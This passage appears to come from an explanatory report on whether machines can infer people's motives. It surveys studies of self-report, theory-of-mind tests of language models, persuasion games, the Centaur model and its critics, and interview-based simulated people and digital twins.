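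Unreliable testimony can still be useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 96% of people who offer help because they want to help give that as their motive, and that 80% of people who offer help because they want credit give the same answer. The remaining 4% and 20% say they want credit. An observer who considers the two motives equally likely and then hears Ana say that she wanted to help should be about 55% confident that she did, so her answer is weak evidence. If she says instead that she wanted credit, the observer should be about 83% confident that she did. To use her answer this way, the observer needs some idea of how often people with each motive give each answer.

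The third premise is the underdetermination problem from Ruth's case. It means that motives cannot be inferred from behaviour without assumptions, but people make such assumptions too. The argument also treats words and actions separately, although they may be more informative together. If Ana says she just wants to help but then never replies to private requests, the mismatch is evidence about her motives.

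It does not follow that machines cannot learn people's real motives. Even if each source of evidence is insufficient alone, together they could be enough to identify many motives. If the argument did work, it would also show that therapists and old friends cannot learn anyone's real motives, since they too rely on what people say and do.

### What survives of the argument

The safest conclusion is that training data contain people's rationalisations. A language model trained to predict how people explain themselves will learn to give the explanations people give, including the wrong ones. More text will not necessarily correct them. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people use the same cultural theories to explain their own behaviour and other people's, so both kinds of explanation will often contain the same mistakes. For example, a model could be trained on thousands of accounts that say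 people help out of kindness, and few that mention who else was present, which can also affect whether someone helps.

There is also no sure standard for checking a machine's account of someone's motive. If a machine tells Ana that she wanted credit, she may deny it because she is deceiving herself, or agree because she is as suggestible as the people who defended photographs they had rejected. Her picture stories are another imperfect measure. Experiments help, but they usually reveal an average effect across a group. They can show that an audience makes people more or less likely to help without showing that it influenced Ana on Monday. It is therefore hard to know whether the machine is right about her, but this does not show that it is wrong. Agreement between several imperfect measures would still be a reason for confidence, provided that they do not all share the same bias.

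The most radical conclusion is that there is sometimes no fact about what a person's motive was. In the stocking study, something caused each shopper's choice, but there may be no fact about what she preferred in the pair she chose. The same could be true of Ana's motive if she spoke up on impulse and nothing in her mind made the offer an attempt to help rather than to impress. Mixed motives are different. If Ana wanted both to help and to be seen, and would have stayed silent if she had lacked either wish, then it is true that she had both motives.

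If there is no fact about a person's motive, a machine that fails to find one has not missed anything. If it named a motive anyway, it would be confabulating on Ana's behalf. It is hard to say how common such cases are, but Antony's point about the stockings suggests that psychologists may have exaggerated their number by studying choices in which people had no reason to prefer one option.

### Motives that other people can see

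Other people may be able to detect a motive that is hidden from the person who has it. Latané and Darley detected an influence that their participants denied, and McClelland's coders found themes in people's stories that did not match what those people said about themselves. According to *On Unconscious Influences (Part 1)* (2017), unconscious influences should produce characteristic inconsistencies in a person's decisions, because they do not interact with the person's conscious beliefs and desires. Ana may believe that she helps whoever has the nearest deadline. If her offers over a year depend more on whether her manager is present, a colleague who has the meeting minutes could notice this before she does.

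Trivers's explanation is that people hide motives from themselves in order to hide them from others. But self-deception mainly removes signs of lying, such as nervousness. Ana can look perfectly sincere and still offer help only when her manager is there. Her self-deception should therefore work better against someone who talks to her once than against someone who can compare what she does in many situations.

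That observer could still misread the pattern. Perhaps Ana volunteers in meetings because she hears about deadlines there, and her manager happens to attend. Telling her about a deadline in private would help show which explanation is right, even if she is sincerely mistaken about it.

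## Do language models reason about minds or match social cues?

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal from associative theory of mind. Causal theory of mind means treating mental states as causes of behaviour, so that one can work out how behaviour would change if those states changed. Someone who tells Ana about a deadline in private, to see whether she still offers to help, must have some idea of what causes her offers. Associative theory of mind means predicting behaviour from cues that usually accompany it, without a model of what causes it. A colleague who has only noticed that people tend to volunteer when a manager is in the room could predict Ana's next offer this way.

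Reasoning about minds and matching social cues usually give the same forecast in familiar situations. To find out which one a language model uses, researchers need situations where the forecasts differ, and the first tests did not reliably provide them.

### Sally's marble

Psychologists developed the false-belief task in the 1980s to study children. In the best-known version, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, someone moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it when she returns. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know about the move. Children usually begin to give this answer around age four.

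Moore and colleagues point out that someone can answer correctly just by knowing that people look for things where they last saw them. Applying that rule doesn't require attributing a belief to Sally or keeping that belief separate from the facts. Language models also have an advantage over children, since their training text is likely to include versions of the story with the answers.

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that recent language models could solve written false-belief tasks. Within weeks Tomer Ullman, one of the researchers behind *Help or Hinder*, replied that small changes to the stories made the models fail. If the box has glass sides, for example, Sally can see her marble when she comes in, but a system that has learned how such stories usually go may still answer "the basket".

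In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues gave people and language models a wider set of tests, covering false beliefs, irony and faux pas. According to Nguyen's survey in *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), language models did about as well as adults on some of these tests, including false beliefs and irony. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) notes that one model, LLaMA2, beat people only at recognising faux pas. That success may have come from a tendency to say that characters did not know things, regardless of the story.

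The dispute was hard to settle with tests like these, because a model could answer a familiar story correctly from memory or get an altered one wrong through careless reading, as people also do. Cuzzolin has the impression that most researchers are now sceptical.

### Fruit and films

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026), Muchovej, Royka and colleagues at Yale University tried to test directly for a causal model. They argue that a theory of mind is a unified set of principles about how mental states cause behaviour. It should be coherent, combining beliefs, desires and costs systematically, and abstract enough to apply in very different settings. It should also be consistent, so that whoever has it uses the same principles to predict actions and to explain them. A machine's theory of mind could have all these features and still differ from the human one.

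In November 2024, the team tested GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model. In one setting, a character, Jason, stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, and Jason may be wrong about what they hold. He likes at least one of the fruits. The researchers asked GPT-4o which container he would open, for all 243 combinations of his beliefs, his desires and the actual contents.

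GPT-4o's answers fitted a model of rational human planning better than they fitted versions of that model that left out beliefs, desires or costs. The planning model chose the box, which was the nearer container, in 85% of cases, because Jason has a reason to cross the room only if he thinks the box contains nothing he likes. But a rule that always chose the box fitted GPT-4o's answers less well than the planning model did, so GPT-4o was not simply picking the nearer container. Muchovej and colleagues accept that GPT-4o's answers may be coherent.

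They then turned the same problem into a story about a film festival. The character doesn't speak the local language and isn't sure what is showing. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each lasts two hours. The films are action, romance or a mixture. Waiting replaces walking, and every situation with the fruit has exactly one counterpart with the films. If GPT-4o used abstract principles, its answers in the two settings should match.

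| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between fruit and films | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| What the character will do | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| What he believes | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| What he wants | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| What he believes and wants, together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

GPT-4o's inferences about beliefs carried over fairly well, but its inferences about desires hardly did. When the character behaved in equivalent ways, GPT-4o often drew different conclusions about what the character liked. The result for desires matters most for judging whether a machine can tell why Ana offered to help.

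Some of the mismatch in predicted actions may be reasonable, because waiting an extra 85 minutes for a film is not obviously as bad as walking 50 steps for an apple. Muchovej and colleagues suspect that this difference made GPT-4o less accurate. But the cases differed in the same way when GPT-4o was inferring beliefs, and its answers agreed much better there.

GPT-4o may have several narrow theories of mind, such as one for fruit and another for films. To test this, the researchers checked whether its answers were consistent within each setting. Suppose GPT-4o is told that Jason crossed the room to the basket, and it infers that he likes oranges. If it is then told that Jason likes oranges, with everything else the same, it should predict that he will cross the room. Even if the inference is wrong, a system with one set of principles would make predictions that fit its own explanations.

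The researchers scored this in two ways. The strict method used Bayes' rule to calculate what GPT-4o should have inferred, given its own predictions, and compared this with what it did infer. The lenient method accepted any inference that led GPT-4o to predict the action it had been explaining. GPT-4o fell short on both methods, in both settings, of the near-perfect score the researchers required, and they conclude that its predictions of actions are unrelated to its inferences about minds. But they report no human scores on these tests, and people might not be perfectly consistent over hundreds of questions either. They tested only one model, which is now more than two years old, and their expectation that other models would do similarly is a guess.

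### A target that never volunteers anything

Ana's colleague can ask her questions, which nobody can do with a character in a story. Moore and colleagues built a game in which asking questions matters. One player, the persuader, tries to get another, the target, to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, which in a game about AI policy are the safety and control of language models, the speed of development and public trust. The target may want each of these to go up or down, or may not care, and it knows only five of the proposals' nine effects.

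The researchers designed every game so that the target starts out preferring a proposal the persuader doesn't want. If the target learned everything, it would switch to another proposal the persuader doesn't want. It chooses the persuader's favourite only if it learns two particular facts without learning certain others. In one game, the persuader wins by saying that proposal A speeds up development and proposal C makes language models less safe. If the persuader also reveals that proposal B speeds up development and increases public trust, the target chooses B.

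Stating facts at random rarely works. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two are ruinous and five make no difference. If a persuader states n facts at random, with repeats allowed, the chance of winning is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of never stating a ruinous fact. The part in brackets is the chance of stating both necessary facts, given that no ruinous one came up. The whole expression peaks at about 7.5%, when n is 6.

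Moore and colleagues ran the game with three kinds of target: a computer program, people playing an assigned role, and people with their own opinions. The persuaders were people and o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that reasons at length before it answers. They could see what the target knew and valued in some games but not in others.

| Target | What the target knew and valued | Games o3 won | Games people won |
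|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Computer program | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| People in an assigned role | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People in an assigned role | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own opinions | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own opinions | Shown | 94% | 54% |

The clearest test comes from the computer program, which always chose the proposal that best served its values, given the information it had. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered anything, and rhetoric had no effect on it. When the program's information and values were hidden from o3, o3 did no better than chance. It asked an average of 4.7 questions and stated 5.3 facts per game, whereas people asked 6.1 questions and stated 2.5 facts. People cut their questions to 3.4 when they could already see the answers, while o3 changed its behaviour less.

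Moore and colleagues take this as a sign that people built a causal model of the target and that o3 relied on associations, but they acknowledge other explanations. o3 may be bad at planning several steps ahead or at keeping track of what it has yet to find out. It may also be at a disadvantage with such an uncooperative partner, since its training text consists largely of conversations between cooperative people. GPT-4o, which interpreted the persuaders' messages for the program, may have misread some of them.

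The 65% success rate is also hard to explain by association alone. To win those games, o3 had to select the facts that would lead a target with certain values to choose A, and leave out the facts that would lead it to choose B. This looks a lot like working out what would change if the target's beliefs changed. Moore and colleagues argue that o3 could have succeeded by matching the target's listed preferences to the proposals, but then people could have done the same in the hidden games once they had asked their questions. In those games, o3 clearly failed to get the information it needed. People did no better when they could see the target's knowledge and values, which suggests that they struggled instead to work out which facts to state.

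### Why persuading people does not show understanding

o3 did far better when the targets were people. It won about half of the hidden games against people in an assigned role, although it asked them only 0.4 questions per game. Its lead over human persuaders in those games was not statistically significant, but its lead when the information was shown was.

Human targets made the task easier by volunteering what they wanted to know or cared about. They may also have gone along with the persuader when two proposals seemed equally good, whereas the program kept its original choice. People's choices were never worse for them than the program's would have been, and in 19% of games they were better, so people were not simply making mistakes.

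The researchers also worked out what the program would have chosen after reading the same conversations. In the hidden games, messages from o3 and from the human persuaders would each have persuaded it only 2% of the time. The humans and o3 both won in ways that did not depend on picking exactly the right facts.

In the last experiment, the targets had their own opinions, so a persuader could also try to change what the targets cared about. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. It succeeded in 94% of the games with shown information, but there were only 18 of these games. The researchers had to discard more than half of the experiment's games, mostly because the target's first choice did not match the preferences inferred from a survey.

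The more recent *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But persuading people doesn't require understanding them. A good charity leaflet can also raise money from thousands of people, and a persuader can succeed with well-rehearsed arguments, many facts or a confident tone without learning anything about the listener.

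The same reasoning applies to human persuaders, who asked human targets fewer than two questions per game and so apparently also relied on general-purpose arguments. Success would be evidence of understanding only if it depended on judging the target correctly. Moore and colleagues suspect that judging the target correctly matters more with people who scrutinise what they hear, and that human persuaders might do better than o3 with such people, but they have not tested this.

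### Newer models

o3 is no longer a leading model, and three studies from June to October 2026 tested newer ones on related abilities.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the false-belief task. The system has to give Sally a false belief rather than say where she will look. It can move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but it can't talk to them. To make Sally believe that the marble is in the basket when it is in the box, the system has to let her see the marble go into the basket, send her out, and then move it to the box. Harder tasks involve several beliefs at once, or one character's beliefs about what another believes.

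GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, succeeded in 350 of the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 209, and two older Claude models together succeeded in one. Human participants did better than every model except GPT-5, although their lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not statistically clear. The comparison between humans and models is rough because the humans used a click-and-drag display while the models worked with text.

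GPT-5's performance varied more than people's across settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception. Slater and colleagues think this may mean that it lacks a single general ability, but with only 120 tasks per setting, chance could account for much of the variation. Stronger evidence comes from a version of the tasks in which GPT-5 read about the events and answered questions about what the characters believed. It got at least one question wrong for 102 of the false-belief tasks, yet completed 74 of them. Its failures would probably coincide more often if it used the same model of belief to answer questions and to plan. Some failures may have been isolated slips, but the pattern resembles GPT-4o's inconsistency between predicting and explaining.

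The characters in these tasks go where the system sends them and have no relevant desires. Their beliefs follow from what they have seen. The tasks are therefore more like the games in which o3 could see the target's mental states than the games in which it had to discover them.

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had people and language models play games in which they had to learn about an opponent from its moves. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponents ranged in sophistication from one that did not reason about the player to one that reasoned about what the player expected it to do. GPT-5 scored higher than people against every opponent, and its results improved as opponents became more sophisticated, while people's declined slightly. GPT-5's earnings did not differ significantly from people's in another game, in which an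 employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect.

Nobody told GPT-5 how its opponents reasoned, so these results are evidence that language models can infer some hidden things from an interaction. But the models could consult a record of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, whereas people had to rely on memory and choose within three or four seconds. Sohail and colleagues inferred how GPT-5 reasoned by fitting mathematical models to its choices. In the employee game, the best-fitting model was one in which GPT-5 considered how its own choices influenced the employer. That model predicted that GPT-5 would change its choice in 43% of rounds, but it actually did so in 53%.

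The researchers also found that a model can play well without predicting the other player's choices accurately. When they told Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, to predict the employer's choice before making its own, its earnings rose by more than half, even though its predictions were less accurate than a coin toss.

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, measured prediction separately from success. In their game of hide-and-seek, a seeker tries to make the same choice as a hider, who tries to make a different one. The opponents were programs, so the researchers knew exactly what each one predicted the other player would do. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of good moves. It then scored better in both roles against the sort of opponent it had trained on, but its estimates of the opponent's next choice had about two and a half times the error of always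 answering 50%. This is possible because the best move depends only on which choice is more likely, so an estimate of 51% leads to the same move as an estimate of 99%.

Xie and colleagues also tested the newer GPT-5.4. Over 54 decisions, it chose the best available move 67% of the time when it had to estimate what the opponent expected, and 96% of the time when the researchers told it what the opponent expected. In a separate set of 216 decisions, its estimates of what the opponent expected were less accurate than always answering 50%. Even its success when told what the opponent expected is weak evidence of a causal model, because a seeker who knows that the hider expects it to look on the left can follow a simple rule and look on the right.

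Much like o3, GPT-5.4 was therefore far better at using information about another player's mind than at obtaining it. Newer models match or outperform people at producing beliefs and at playing some strategic games, but it is less clear that they match people at working out what someone believes from an interaction. None of the three studies repeated Moore and colleagues' hidden games or included the leading systems of autumn 2026. The studies also leave open whether newer models are better at inferring desires, because the rules of the games fixed what the opponents wanted.

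### Beliefs inside the network

Anyone who agrees with Block will want to know how a system reaches its answers, and researchers can investigate this in models whose internal workings they can inspect. As a language model processes a story, it produces thousands of numbers for each word. Researchers can look for a weighted sum of these numbers, called a linear probe, that indicates, for example, whether Sally thinks the marble is in the basket.

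In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Zhu, Zhang and Wang found that probes could read what different characters believed from a model's internal activations. A probe may pick up information that the model never uses, so they also altered the activations. Nguyen's survey reports that this substantially changed how well the models answered false-belief questions, so the representations do affect the answers.

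Nguyen also describes later work in which probes were more accurate on larger models. Even a tiny model, Pythia-70m, accurately represented what an all-knowing observer would believe. But an all-knowing observer believes whatever is true in the story, which is easier to represent than what Sally believes when she is wrong.

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al., 2025) traces how a model represents what characters believe. In the test stories, two characters each change the state of an object, sometimes without seeing what the other does. The model gives the characters, objects and states internal labels by order of appearance, and stores together the labels for a character, the object they change and its new state. When asked what a character believes about an object, the model uses these labels to look back to the right state. If the story includes a statement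 that one character can see the other, the model uses it to update the beliefs it attributes to the observer.

This takes more than recognising a familiar plot, because the answer depends on who saw what. But it is still close to record-keeping. A system could accurately track which facts go with which character without treating a belief as something that makes people act.

These studies tested for representations of beliefs, not desires. The closest result on desires in Nguyen's survey is that probes can identify a user's characteristics from a model's internal activity, with about 80% accuracy in real conversations. A user's age or education may help a system predict what the user wants, but these are the sort of cues an associative system would use.

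Representations of desires would also be harder to verify. To build a probe, researchers need many examples for which they already know the answer. They can establish what Sally believes in a story by describing what she saw. They can also write stories that state what a fictional Ana wants, but to check a probe on the real Ana, they would already have to know her motive.

### What would decide between the two accounts

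Xie and colleagues think a stronger case for theory of mind would need accurate predictions during live interaction, on tasks where reasoning about beliefs leads to different actions than simpler strategies do. The predictions would also have to depend on what the other player really believes. Researchers could apply the same standard to desires and combine it with the Yale team's consistency test and with changes made inside the model.

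Suppose a system has to learn, without being told, whether a colleague, Ana, wants to help or wants credit. Ana wants credit but speaks warmly about teamwork, so the usual cues are misleading. The system has to choose requests to send her that would distinguish between the two motives, such as asking for help in a private message. Researchers then ask it to predict what she will do in situations unlike any in its training text. Finally, they find whatever inside the system represents her wish for credit and replace it with a representation of a wish to help, changing nothing else.

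If the system has a causal model, this one change should alter many of its predictions together. It should predict fewer refusals in private and less annoyance when the manager thanks someone else. It should also explain her earlier offers differently, while its estimate of what she knows about the deadline stays the same. If the system relies on associations, its predictions should change unevenly, depending on which situations resemble its training text. Choosing unhelpful requests would be weaker evidence that it relies on associations because, as with o3, the cause might be poor planning.

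The result could also be mixed, because a system might have a good causal model of how people behave in offices but not of how they behave at film festivals. People should also take the behavioural parts of the test, since they lost most of their hidden games against the program.

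## How well models predict individual people, and what accuracy shows

Most tests of theory of mind use fictional characters or computer programs, so researchers can decide what those characters want and believe. They can't do that for a person like Ana, but they can check whether a model correctly predicts what real people choose or say. Three lines of work have done this on a large scale, using people's choices in psychology experiments, long interviews, and "digital twins" built from detailed personal information.

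### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. The researchers built a dataset, Psych-101, from 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They wrote out each person's session as text. In one experiment, for example, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines, and the text gives the instructions, then lists each choice and the points it earned. To make Centaur, the researchers further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices in these texts.

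They trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. Before each choice, Centaur could read the instructions and everything the participant had done so far, and it gave each option a probability. Its score was the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it had given to the option the person then took, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and psychologists' specialised models of each task scored 0.56. Since e^(−0.44) is about 0.64, Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 64%. Converting the team's other scores in the same way gives this table:

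| What was new in the test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| The story around the task | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| The number of options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| The whole subject (logical reasoning) | 19% | 15% | None available |

The rows can't be compared with each other because some tasks are harder to predict than others. In the second row, a game about spaceships looking for treasure became a game about magic carpets. In the third, the new game had three options, while the closest games in the training data had two. The specialised model did badly there partly because its settings came from a two-option game.

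Centaur had not trained on the new participants, but by the middle of a session its input included dozens of their choices. If someone tends to repeat her last choice, Centaur can adjust its predictions accordingly, whereas the specialised models used one set of parameters for everybody. Binz and colleagues ran a further check on two experiments for which they could estimate an upper limit on how predictable people's choices are. When Centaur had to predict each choice without the earlier ones as input, it only matched the specialised models and reached about half of the estimated limit. In those two experiments, then, its advantage came from the earlier choices.

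Binz and colleagues claim that Centaur captures human behaviour across many domains and can guide the development of theories. They describe turning it into a theory of the mind as the next step.

### Whether Centaur uses the task or the pattern of choices

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) tested what Centaur bases its predictions on by separating the task description from the list of past choices. Centaur still beat the specialised models when given no task description, but did worse than them on other tasks when given no past choices. Xie and Zhu concluded that it may have learned a shortcut that ignores the task.

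Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on altered versions of the four tasks it predicted best. In one of these tasks, people decide which trees to plant in two gardens and learn from the points they get. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the researchers removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always choose J. It beat them on two of the four when the researchers removed everything except the keys people had pressed. Liu and Ding take this as a sign that Centaur does not understand instructions and relies on statistical cues.

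The false order is a weaker test than it looks, because Centaur was trained to predict what a participant does, and the text showed a participant who had pressed other keys as well. A human observer predicting that person's choices would also ignore the order. Centaur also did better with the original text than under any of the three changes, so the instructions and descriptions were helping it. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that the Centaur programme "is not refuted", though he thought the burden of proof had shifted. Centaur's team did not answer Live Science's questions before the article appeared.

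Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the shortcut explanation on many more tasks. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 in much the same way and ran eight of them on 27 experiments while removing more and more of the text. They measured how much of each model's advantage over random guessing survived:

| What the model could read | Advantage kept |
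|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the full instructions | 84% |
| The same, with vague words such as "a shape" or "some points" for what people saw and won | −12% |
| Past choices, with only the list of possible answers | −26% |

If the models had relied on past choices alone, the last row would have been close to 100%. On average, their predictions also depended on what the participant had seen and won. Xie and Zhu's result held for the two tasks where they had found it, but not in general.

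The negative figures suggest some caution about the size of the effect. Missing information should push a model towards guessing, but these models did worse than that. They had never trained on text with the details blanked out, so the unfamiliar wording probably also worsened their predictions. Oh and Gobet ran these tests on their own models, so Centaur itself could differ.

However, they also found that a model with less than a hundredth of Centaur's parameters could match it on new participants in experiments from the training data. On eighteen experiments outside that data, only three of the fourteen models beat the best model not trained on Psych-101. Most of what the models had learned from people's choices was therefore useful only for experiments like those in their training data.

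### Unlike a person

Other critics looked at how Centaur behaves when it takes part in an experiment itself. Binz and colleagues had tried this with three experiments and found results much like people's. In one slot-machine game, Centaur averaged 54 points and people 53. Namazova, Musslick and colleagues (2025) found instead that the behaviour Centaur generates differs systematically from human data, even though the model predicts people's next choices well.

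According to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a news report from *Science*, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, where people commonly manage about seven, and could give reaction times of one millisecond when asked to respond quickly. Centaur had been trained on human results from digit-memory experiments, which are part of Psych-101. Bowers and colleagues argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that nobody had given Centaur tests it was likely to fail, and that predicting behavior successfully does not explain it.

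Some of this criticism is about whether Centaur models the human mind, not whether it understands the people it predicts. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) points out that Centaur always does the same task, continuing a story about somebody in an experiment, rather than 160 different ones. That is a good objection to calling Centaur a general theory of cognition. But anyone who predicts what Ana will do next is also continuing a story about her, and may still understand her. The digits are a problem for both questions, since an observer who expected a participant to remember 256 of them would be badly wrong about her.

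### Simulating people from interviews

The only information Centaur has about a participant is what they do during one session. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park and colleagues (2024) gave a language model far more information about each person. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and used each interview to build a simulated version of that person, called an agent. They then compared the agents' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances, with the people's own answers.

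*Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the 85% accuracy usually reported for the agents is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers after two weeks. Suppose Ana takes the survey twice and gives the same answer to 80% of the questions. If her agent matches 68% of her answers, its score is 68/80, or 85%. Dividing by her consistency is reasonable, because we can hardly expect an agent to agree with Ana more often than she agrees with herself. But it means that the agents matched fewer than 85% of people's actual answers.

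Agents given just facts such as a person's age and sex scored about 70% on the same scale, so the two-hour interviews added only roughly 15 percentage points.

Results for single questions varied a lot. These three come from the same survey:

| Subject of the question | Answers matched | Relative to people's own consistency | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the person has moved since age 16 | 75% | 85% | 0.72 |
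| Whether women are suited to politics | 78% | 88% | 0.28 |
| Public spending on roads and bridges | 44% | 61% | 0.14 |

The agents matched about the same share of answers to the first two questions, but the correlations are very different. The correlation measures whether the agents gave higher answers for people who gave higher answers themselves. Most people probably gave the same answer about women in politics, so an agent could be right about most of them without being able to identify those who disagreed. Where someone has lived is also likely to come up in an interview about her life.

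The survey records what people say, so it is a poor test of whether an agent knows their motives. If Ana tells an interviewer that she doesn't care about status, her agent will probably give the same answer on the survey. Ana will repeat it there too, so the agent will be marked correct even if she does care about status.

### Digital twins

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea and got much less encouraging results. A digital twin is a language model given detailed information about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. The researchers compared twins with the people they were meant to copy in a large set of studies. Their baseline was the same language model without the personal information.

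The average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's own was 0.20, which is weak. If answers follow the usual bell curve, someone using the twins to guess which of two randomly chosen people will give the higher answer would be right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the baseline, which gave much the same answers for everybody.

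This does not contradict the 85% from the interview study. That figure is the share of matching answers, adjusted for people's inconsistency, while the figure for the twins is a correlation. The table above shows how far apart the two measures can be even for a single question. The projects also gave their models different information and asked different things. Still, the twins result suggests that "85% accurate" does not mean "85% of the way to knowing this person".

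Twins can also be judged by how their answers relate to each other. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) examines whether twins' answers to a personality questionnaire are related in the same way as people's. A twin could match many of Ana's answers and still give a combination of answers that no person would.

### Right about the group, wrong about its members

Many uses of simulated people don't depend on predicting each individual accurately. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) simulates how Canadian adults with different skills would judge their government's AI strategy. It lists earlier simulations of vaccine hesitancy and of a basic income in a society of more than 10,000 agents. For these purposes, it may be enough to predict how many people will hold each opinion.

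A model can predict a group's total, or most of its members' choices, without information about any particular member. Suppose 60 of the 100 employees at Ana's firm would agree to a private request for help, and two models predict who will agree with no information about Ana herself. The first model is given the total and picks 60 names at random. It gets the total exactly right, but on average it is right about only 52 people: 36 who would agree and 16 who would refuse. The second model predicts that everybody will agree. It is right about 60 people but overestimates the total by 40.

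Averages hide errors about individuals when the errors cancel out. If a model overestimates how helpful Ana is and underestimates her colleague by the same amount, its average for the office can still be exactly right.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that accurately predicted how groups of Europeans would answer survey questions, without learning from interviews or individual records. The questions had not appeared in its training, though similar ones had. On average, about 4.5% of its predicted answers would have had to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographic facts and 5.6% for using the national result for every group. Most of the accuracy was therefore available without knowing anything about the groups or their members.

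Models can also be wrong about groups. The same study cites research in which language models distorted the spread of opinion and exaggerated the effects they were supposed to reproduce.

### Tests that separate reasons from habits

Some people who think prediction amounts to understanding would ask whether these models are accurate in the right situations. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), which is about models of vision, states that data support a claim only if the method could have shown the claim to be false. If a model of Ana's habits and a model of her reasons would both pass a test, passing it is no evidence for either. Bowers similarly points out that an analogue clock and a digital one can show the same time although they work differently.

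Testing models in new situations is one way to tell the two kinds apart. Centaur did well in several, which is the best evidence in its favour. But one of these tests replaced spaceships with magic carpets, which changes neither what people can win nor how they can win it. The extra slot machine and the logic questions are bigger changes, so Centaur's success with them is harder to explain by memorised patterns. Even there, it could usually learn from what the person had just done in the new task.

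Changing the incentives is a tougher test. Someone who chooses the left-hand machine because it pays well will switch when it stops paying, but someone who chooses it out of habit may not. A researcher could reverse the rewards partway through a game and check whether a model predicts that people will switch machines. Oh and Gobet did not run this test, but their models did much worse without information about what people saw and won, so the models probably use rewards to predict people's choices. They might still predict those choices incorrectly if the rewards changed.

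The most informative cases are those where two motives lead to different acts, as in some economic games. In the ultimatum game, a player offers to share a sum of money, and if the other player refuses the offer, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, the other player has to accept. Someone who offers half in the first game may be fair or may be afraid of a refusal. In the second game, a fair player still gives a good share, while a player who was only afraid gives little. This is the same comparison as Ana's public and private offers. A model that is given her offer in the first game and correctly predicts whether she will change it in the second has probably picked up something about why she made it.

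None of the accuracy figures above comes from a test like this. Binz and colleagues came nearest, with a task from a study of how people use other players' hidden motives to predict what those players will do. Centaur took the role of a participant and predicted choices in four economic games. It was right 64% of the time about human players but only 35% of the time about an artificial player whose choices had matching statistics, so it must have used more than how often each choice occurs. But the researchers were testing whether Centaur made the same mistakes as people, which it did. Knowing how people usually play would be enough to explain the result.

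Park and colleagues also had their agents predict what people would do in economic games. Even an accurate prediction of what someone does in a single game doesn't establish their motive. The digital twins predict individuals so weakly that there is little success to explain, whether by reasons or by habits.

An accurate model can help researchers find an explanation even if it doesn't provide one itself. In an example from Binz and colleagues, people chose between two products rated by four experts of varying reliability. A language model generated the rule that people count the favourable ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Centaur predicted the choices much better than this rule did. Among the choices that only Centaur got right, the researchers saw that people sometimes sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. They changed the rule to weigh both the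 number of favourable ratings and the experts' reliability, and it then fitted the choices as well as Centaur did. People can understand the new rule, but it describes only how people used the ratings, not why they wanted the product.

Better data would allow sharper tests. Oh and Gobet point out that researchers cannot follow any participant from one experiment to another in Psych-101 or in its successor, Psych-201, which is 3.5 times the size. Researchers therefore cannot use either collection to test whether knowing how a person behaves in one situation helps predict how that person will behave in a different one.

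## Can a machine know a person's motives better than the person does?

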